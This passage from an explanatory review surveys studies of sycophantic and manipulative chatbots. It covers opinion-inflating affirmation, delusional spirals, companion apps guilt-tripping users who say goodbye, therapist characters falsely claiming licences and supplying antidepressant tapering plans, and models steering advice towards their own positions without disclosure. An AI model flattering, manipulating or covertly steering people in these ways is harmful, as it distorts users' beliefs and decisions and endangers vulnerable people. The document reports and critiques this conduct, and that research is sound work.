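Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether one-sided evidence or praise does more to change beliefs. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments on political opinions with a total of 3,285 participants.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design of the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with a chatbot that questioned them, and a third with unmodified GPT-4o. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with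 GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeing ones did the opposite. The affirming chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and split the affirming and disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Removing a chatbot's compliments could therefore make it less pleasant to use without much changing its effect on beliefs. Five accurate points about burnout, all in favour of leaving, may do more to change the payroll officer's mind than "You deserve better".

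Participants in these experiments also regarded the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. This is similar to mistaking a chatbot for a candid friend. People discount advice from sources they consider biased, which would lead these participants to discount the chatbots that disagreed with them.

The payroll officer has months of experience with her manager to weigh against whatever a chatbot tells her, whereas most people's knowledge of gun control is second-hand. Personal beliefs like hers could therefore be harder to shift than opinions about gun control. They could also be easier to confirm, since the chatbot has heard only her side.

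### Beliefs about a conflict

Three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants in the United States, come closer to personal advice and concerned conflicts with another person. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. Each participant read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of their actions, then wrote a message to the other person.

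In study 3, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with either an affirming or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers checked that the affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products did. In all three studies, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

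| Study | Participants | Set-up | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| 3 | 800 | Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

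The table compares people who received affirming replies with people who received disapproving ones. In the live chat, the affirmed group rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right, compared with about 4.2 in the other group. Their willingness to repair was about 4.4, compared with about 4.9. Differences in points are a better guide than percentages, which depend on the scale starting at 1. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the 62% figure would have been 89%.

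Both effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three set-ups. People know far more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones, and they have often settled on a view long before the chat. The average shift of half a point in willingness to apologise is modest, but it followed a single conversation.

A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either rating compared with a neutral, machine-like one. Participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought an AI system, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. Reminding the payroll officer that she is talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect her.

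The replies had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Some participants called the affirming chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", in line with what Rathje and colleagues found for political subjects. The researchers also noticed that affirming replies were less likely to mention how things might look to the other person, which may be one reason they made participants less willing to make amends. Someone angry with her manager would find this omission hard to spot, because everything in the reply may be reasonable.

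In studies 2a and 3, affirmation made people 13% more willing to consult the same source about a similar question. They also rated the chatbot 6% to 8% higher for competence and 6% to 9% higher for integrity. A user who returns to a source because it agreed with her last time will get more agreement, and if she counts each reply as new evidence, her confidence will keep rising, as it did in the worked example.

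Nearly all of these results are ratings that people gave immediately after one exchange. Nobody checked whether participants in the live chat went on to apologise, or whether they still felt in the right a week later. The closest measure of behaviour is the letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received an affirming one. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

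### The missing neutral reply

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from affirmation. The affirming chatbot may have raised people's sense of being right, the disapproving one may have lowered it, or both. In the worked example, the friend's agreement raises the payroll officer's confidence from 60% to 80%, while disagreement lowers it to 30%. A study that compared only these two outcomes would find a gap of 50 points, most of it due to the disagreement.

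In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's view, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. The language model then revised the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any remaining approval. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective.

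This null result is evidence against the idea that a single affirming conversation turns people against whoever they have quarrelled with. It does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, since people can feel they are in the right without blaming the other person. But it makes it more likely that much of the difference in their study came from the disapproving replies. Similarly, in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people who used a neutral one.

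If that is right, a flattering reply about a conflict harms the user mainly by depriving them of a correction. Someone who was in the wrong loses more if they had a candid friend to ask instead than if they would otherwise have asked nobody.

A neutral reply is also harder to produce than it sounds. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, adds a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

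People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learnt more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of deeper engagement. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Feeling that you have learnt something is weak evidence that you have, and people whose views are challenged write more because they have something to answer. The result for the ordinary chatbot is more useful. In Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, too, a model without special instructions had about the same effect as one designed to confirm what people thought. The affirming versions in these experiments are therefore probably a better guide than the neutral ones to how an ordinary chatbot affects people.

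### Long conversations and delusions

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months. A few of them have lost their jobs, families or lives because of beliefs they came to hold. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. The Human Line Project, an organisation for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of users becoming dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

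Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether agreement alone could have this effect on a perfectly rational user. They simulated users who begin undecided between a true and a false view. In each of 100 rounds, the user states whichever view she leans towards, with some randomness, and the chatbot receives two pieces of information and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user stated, even if that means making something up. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

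Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false view by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more reports for the false view than against it to become 99% sure of it. Users almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of them did when every reply was sycophantic.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the simulation, each piece of information has a 40% chance of supporting the false view, so a user who hears it from an impartial chatbot gradually drifts towards the truth. If the user has just stated the false view, a sycophantic chatbot with two true facts to choose from can find one that supports it 64% of the time. The user then drifts towards the false view without hearing a false statement. A chatbot that gives the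 payroll officer only accurate information about burnout could mislead her in the same way.

Warning the user helped more. Chandra and colleagues told some simulated users how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but these users had to infer how often it was being sycophantic. They became deluded much less often, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate fell because users soon recognised the constant agreement as sycophancy. Warned users found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true information than when it invented claims, and some still became certain of the false view.

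Two well-known cases fit this pattern. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men at some point suspected that the chatbot was merely agreeing with them, but they carried on.

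The simulation shows that agreement can produce a delusion even when the user's reasoning is sound. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, partly because its simulated users hear only from the chatbot. Real people can also get evidence from others, such as a partner who looks sceptical. Someone who has stopped seeing friends, or is too tired to call them, is closer to the simulated user.

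Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied real conversations of this kind using the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some answered an open call for volunteers, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories had been in the news. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

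The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot dismisses counter-evidence", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. About half the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the chatbot was sentient.

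The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. The figures may differ because the lower one is an average across participants, some of whom wrote far more than others. Both figures count summarising what the user has just said, which any good listener does and which accounted for 36% of the chatbots' messages. Better evidence of sycophancy is that 37.5% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Typically, the chatbot would rephrase an idea, extend it a little, and add that it was unique and had enormous implications.

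In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Agreement is most dangerous when users express suicidal or violent thoughts, and the chatbots did not reliably stop agreeing then. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

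The logs cannot show whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues selected people because they had come to harm, and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the 19 have no comparison group. If GPT-4o flattered equally heavy users just as often without their becoming deluded, flattery alone would not explain why these 19 did. It might still have contributed, for instance by affecting only people who were already isolated or unwell, but the researchers had no diagnoses or medical histories to check this. The sample also cannot show how common such cases are.

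The link between romantic messages and long conversations has a similar weakness. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but a user who is already attached is more likely both to invite a declaration and to keep talking. The researchers accounted for how far into the conversation each message came but could not measure how attached the user already was.

A selected sample is better for showing what can happen, and how. These logs are enough to refute any claim that chatbots reliably correct a user who is losing touch with reality. They also record the order of events, which people often misremember. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A sequence like this makes it plausible that the chatbot played a part, but it isn't evidence that the person would have stayed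 well without it.

Stronger evidence on cause is hard to get because no ethics committee would approve a randomised trial that tried to induce delusions. The most useful next step would be to compare these logs with those of people who talked to the same models for as long and came to no harm. AI companies hold far more such conversations than any research team could collect from volunteers. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm.

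## Pressure, steering and handing over decisions

A chatbot can mislead users without pressuring them, simply by agreeing. Some chatbots also pressure users, some steer them towards an answer they did not already have in mind, and some users ask a chatbot to decide for them. Most of this is not coercion, and the difference affects who is responsible.

### Three ways to influence a resignation

Suppose three people want the payroll officer to resign. A friend works out that the officer's savings would last seven months and tells her that two local firms are hiring. The friend is persuading her by giving reasons she can check. A recruiter who earns a fee for each person he places tells her that anyone with self-respect would have left by now. He is manipulating her, because he plays on her exhaustion and shame and tells her nothing about whether she would be better off. Her manager threatens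 to falsely accuse her of theft unless she resigns by Friday. He is coercing her, because the threat leaves her no acceptable alternative.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies the first two ideas to chatbots. A reply is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what someone believes or does by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting mental biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that weaken the person's own decision-making. Both definitions depend on the reply's likely effect, so they apply whether or not a chatbot has intentions.

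One reply can easily do both, as when an accurate list of the signs of burnout ends with "you deserve better than this". Philosophers also disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including making people feel guilty, playing on their fears and making them doubt their own judgment. People usually notice guilt trips and nagging, yet one influential theory defines manipulation as influence that the target does not notice.

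### Whether chatbots coerce

*Coercion*, Kiener's entry for another philosophical encyclopedia, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and a chatbot that only exchanges messages usually controls nothing it could take away. It cannot dismiss the payroll officer or stop her pay. El-Sayed and colleagues called coercive AI capabilities "largely hypothetical" in 2024. A system with access to her email or bank account would have more to threaten her with.

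A chatbot can threaten to withdraw its own company. For someone who treats a companion character as a partner, "if you take that job, I won't be here" threatens a real loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists threats to withdraw friendship as a form of manipulation, commonly called "emotional blackmail". Some theories of coercion might cover them too. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Kiener describes his view, explains coercion by how harmful people consider their alternatives and how much psychological pressure they feel.

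Telling the payroll officer that leaving is the only healthy choice is closer to manipulation. She can still take sick leave or talk to her manager, but the reply makes these options look worse than they are, so she may feel that she has no choice.

An employer or a school, by contrast, can remove real options. Suppose the payroll officer's employer closes its counselling service and refuses stress leave to anyone who has not completed a course with a chatbot. Kiener describes the philosopher David Zimmerman's argument that an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the other person from something better, as when someone offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing them from looking elsewhere. The chatbot course fits this pattern, but the employer is coercing her, not the chatbot, and it is forcing her to use the chatbot, not to take its advice.

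Whether the employer has made her worse off depends on which of two baselines philosophers use: what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. If the firm never had a counsellor, a voluntary chatbot improves on what staff normally get, though it may still fall short of what they are owed. People who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist also have poor options, but almost all theorists think coercion must come from a person or group, not just from bad circumstances.

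### Companion apps and the goodbye

Some of the clearest evidence of pressure comes from companion apps, which offer characters to befriend, date or confide in. These apps mostly earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers benefit when users stay longer. This evidence does not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

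Manipulative replies to users' goodbyes made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app focused on wellbeing, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it brings the rate to 31% across all 1,200 goodbyes.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies described physically restraining the user or refusing permission to go. The language in these replies is coercive, but the user can still close the app.

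To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on GPT-4. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
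| Hint that there was "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that Jessie existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, but the largest gain in time was 82 seconds. Part of that gain is ordinary conversation, since most people who hear that someone has one more thing to say will ask what it is, while a friendly farewell gives them nothing to answer. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who decide for themselves to leave.

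Participants then rated how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. Guilt explained none of the effect, even after the plea, which looks designed to cause it, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to grow attached. Enjoyment explained none of it either. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in about four in ten they answered politely, some apparently out of courtesy to the software.

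In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange and judged the company behind the app. They considered all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. The plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not. The company therefore has little commercial reason to stop using the hint, which also kept people longest.

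A minute and a half hardly matters if it happens once. It might matter if the payroll officer's app did this every night when she should be asleep, but none of these experiments lasted longer than one session.

### A companion character against a doctor

Pressure can do more harm when it turns someone against the person best placed to correct the chatbot. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the US consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America, describes a test of five characters on the companion platform Character.AI. Four characters presented themselves as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. One researcher had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, playing an adult with anxiety and depression who was struggling at work and unhappy with their antidepressant and psychiatrist.

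Two of the five characters eventually supplied a plan for coming off the drug. When the user first suggested stopping, at the 48th message, one of them, a therapist character, asked about side effects and whether the user had told the doctor. Twenty messages later, it still recommended a doctor's guidance, but by about the 97th message it was giving a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that their psychiatrist considered the drug helpful, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment", and soon afterwards advised the user to trust their instincts. The other, a psychiatrist character, didn't supply a plan until about the 150th message.

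One character also claimed to be licensed, and all five promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to use what people write. These claims come close to manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because false credentials and a false promise of privacy could both make someone trust advice they would otherwise question. After the test, the platform emailed the user to say that a character had sent them a message, with a link back to the chat.

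Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens, and Hengesbach and Winters do not present them as a comprehensive review. The researcher kept bringing up stopping the drug, which gave the characters many chances to give in, but a real patient unhappy with a drug might do the same. Character.AI displayed a warning to treat everything as fiction, and a reader who took it seriously would have been safer.

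General assistants share at least part of the problem. Hengesbach and Winters cite OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test consisting of a single question would not detect this.

### Steering towards the model's own answer

In the medication test, the characters gave in to what the user already wanted. A chatbot can also do the opposite and push people towards an answer they did not want. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both sycophancy and this opposite tendency in six general models, using 220 questions with no agreed answer about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI.

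The researchers first made each model choose between two opposing answers, six times per question. They treated its usual choice as its own position, which describes its behaviour and does not imply a belief. In new conversations, they then tried three kinds of request:

- The user asked for the best argument for one side.
- The user had been asked the question by someone else, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through.
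- The user faced the decision personally, leaned towards one side and wanted the same help.

They made each request for both sides. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score meant support for the model's own position. If *a* is the score when the user shares that position and *b* the score when the user opposes it, then:

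pull of the model's position = (a + b) / 2

pull of the user's leaning = (a − b) / 2

A model that agreed with everyone would score +4 and −4, giving a pull of 0 for its own position and 4 for the user's. xAI's Grok 4.6 advised against cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Both replies scored +4, giving a pull of 4 for its own position and 0 for the user's.

When users asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. The models differed much more when users wanted help thinking. The table gives the averages for these requests on public policy.

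| Model | Pull of the model's position | Pull of the user's leaning | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Three models mostly followed the user, two mostly gave no verdict, and Grok leaned towards its own position. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which slightly overstates its average behaviour. The table implies that its replies scored about +2.9 when the user shared its position and about +0.1 when the user opposed it. On average, someone who disagreed with Grok therefore got a roughly neutral reply, whereas Ministral would have given clear support.

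All six models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy. This result is more relevant to personal advice, since what a person owes an employer or a colleague is partly a moral question. When the decision was the user's own, the user's leaning had less influence than in the second kind of request, while the model's position had about the same influence in both.

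The models also usually did not disclose the steering. In the second kind of request, replies criticised only the user's side in 46% of cases when the user opposed the model's position, compared with 16% when the user shared it. Of all these one-sided replies, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view most often, in 42% of its critical replies. When users faced the decision themselves, all the models disclosed a view more often, but still in only 15% of replies overall.

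In one example, the question was whether to "reply all" to a group email just to say thanks. Claude Sonnet 5 told a user who leaned towards doing so that this was worth reconsidering, and told a user who leaned against it that their instinct was generally right. Each reply reads like help with the user's own thinking, but the judges scored both as equally opposed to replying to everyone.

The researchers also looked for signs of the position inside the three models whose weights are public. A simple classifier used Ministral's internal activity on the policy questions to identify the side it would choose with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline guess. Yet Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. When the researchers pushed the internal activity the other way, the advice reversed in two of the three models. This makes it more likely that the position influences the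 advice, though the classifier may partly be detecting something else.

Whether such steering is manipulation depends on the definition. The replies give reasons, as persuasion does, but the reasons are selected to favour one side, and the replies rarely disclose that preference. Sometimes that side is right, as with the question about standing in the aisle while a plane is taxiing, which most people would want a chatbot to discourage. Pradhan and colleagues used one English template and a single reply for each request, and they didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

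These results don't overturn the evidence of sycophancy, because a model can tend to agree with users and still favour certain answers. But they give the payroll officer another reason to be careful. If she says she is leaning towards resigning and the chatbot raises one objection after another, she may take this as independent judgment about her case. It could instead be the model's usual answer on jobs, which a colleague leaning towards staying might also get. She could test this by changing the facts, such as how much she has saved, and seeing whether the advice changes.

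### When users hand over the decision

Some users ask the chatbot to decide for them without being steered into it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general assistant, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

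The ratings measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This potential is severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion. It is severe for value judgments if the user systematically leaves questions of right and wrong to Claude, and for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

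Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about 1 in 300. The payroll officer would probably rate as moderately vulnerable at most. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

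The potential for harm was more common when users were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more reliant on it. It was also more common when users treated Claude as a superior, which the researchers call authority projection. Most often these users treated it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. The same model rated these traits and the potential for harm from the same transcript, so some of the association may come from how the model rated them.

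The risk to users' beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation, and rarely from Claude making things up. The risk to their actions usually came from complete scripts. Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, sometimes with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next one. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers. A resignation letter could easily become such a script if the payroll officer asked Claude what to write, when to send it and how to answer her manager.

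### Potential is not observed harm

The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards. They compare it to a doctor's potential to override a patient's wishes, which comes from controlling the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. A good doctor doesn't override those wishes. Likewise, a user may send a script because it expresses exactly what they meant.

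The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action on a false belief. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study found no distorted value judgments, but people may not notice that their values have shifted.

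Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because most people who regret a message will not return to the same conversation to report it. Regret can also overstate the problem, since someone may disown a message only because it led to a rejection.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months. If the new models alone had caused it, it should have appeared more suddenly.

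Users also brought more personal topics over the year, which explains only part of the rise, because the rates rose within those topics too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that fewer users rated conversations to complain about errors. Troubling personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the sample without becoming more common overall. The data cannot separate these explanations.

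Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation, which is a problem for any company that trains on ratings. Once signs of harm appeared, the ratings depended on whether users had noticed it. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, often expressing regret.

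## How reliance on a validating chatbot grows

The users who kept returning to Claude for their next message had come to rely on it. Reliance means turning to a chatbot regularly for advice or comfort, and it may do no harm. One proposed explanation for how it becomes dependence is that each comforting conversation makes the next one more likely.

The payroll officer could enter the loop on any bad evening. She comes home distressed and describes her day to a chatbot, which replies at once with understanding and takes her side. She feels better. She has now talked about her day, so she no longer wants to ring her friend from the office, who would ask awkward questions and might defend the manager. The next evening she opens the chatbot first. If she loses touch with the friend, she has less company and nobody to correct her, so her evenings may get worse and the chatbot may seem more necessary.

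Researchers have tested the links in this loop separately, using different methods. Some ran randomised experiments, which assign people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot they used. Others surveyed people who had chosen how much to use a chatbot. Surveys can show that heavy users are lonelier, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

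| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Distress or loneliness leads people to a chatbot | Surveys that follow the same people over time |
| An affirming chatbot makes them feel understood | Randomised experiments |
| The conversation brings relief | Randomised experiments that measured mood straight afterwards |
| They feel less need to talk to other people | Randomised experiments, mostly on expectations |
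| They return to the chatbot | Randomised experiments on preferences and intentions, surveys on actual use |
| Less contact with people adds to their distress | Surveys |

### Feeling understood

The evidence is strongest for the middle of the loop, and much of it comes from five experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues ran with 3,075 people in the United States. In one of them, people said they wanted emotional support from someone close to them much more than from an AI system. They also preferred people to AI for validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) and, by a smaller margin, for certainty about what to do next (d = 0.29).

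In the next experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), validation (d = 0.73) and certainty (d = 0.39), but no higher for practical advice. People were therefore getting from the chatbot what they had said they would rather get from friends and family.

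A third experiment tested how this affects the wish to talk to someone else. Each of 592 people named the person they would normally go to about their situation, discussed the situation with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

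Nobody checked whether these people went on to avoid the conversation, or whether they found it hard if they had it. Feeling that you have talked enough can also be good, since someone who has calmed down by midnight doesn't need to wake a friend. The payroll officer loses more by not talking to her friend, who, unlike the chatbot, knows the manager.

### Three weeks of affirmation

For their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The sample matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Chatbot users were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks on topics they picked from a list of 16, and 84% completed them all. The topics were situations in which someone had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers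 chose these because uncritical support could be harmful in such situations.

After their conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, were in a better mood and were more inclined to act on the advice they got than users of the other two chatbots. Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks. It rose for users of both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, even though neither kept a record of earlier conversations, but it rose faster for users of the sycophantic one.

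By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends or family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

They were less satisfied with their real social contacts as well, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). One way to judge the size of this effect is to pick a person at random from each group and ask how often the one from the neutral group would be the more satisfied. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the answer is:

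Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.20 / 1.414) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 0.56

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The person from the neutral group would be more satisfied in about 56 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the choice of chatbot made no difference. Nobody could tell from one person's satisfaction which chatbot she had used. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same shift would leave many people slightly less content with their friends.

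The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03) and felt about equally understood by them. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap explains 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That estimate is less secure than the difference itself, because they randomised which chatbot participants used but not the size of the gap.

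The satisfaction result needs some caution because the researchers had announced satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and two of their main measures, feeling understood by people and intellectual humility, showed no significant effect. The reported comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people who used the sycophantic one were less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot.

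In the experiment, the effects on the main measures were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, so there is little support for the idea that isolated people are the most susceptible. However, a sample of the general public includes few people in a crisis, and moderate differences between subgroups are easy to miss.

In the last of the five experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, for three turns each, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. They chose after only a few minutes, so the result is evidence about why someone would go back a second time, but weak evidence about habits.

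### Repetition and personalisation

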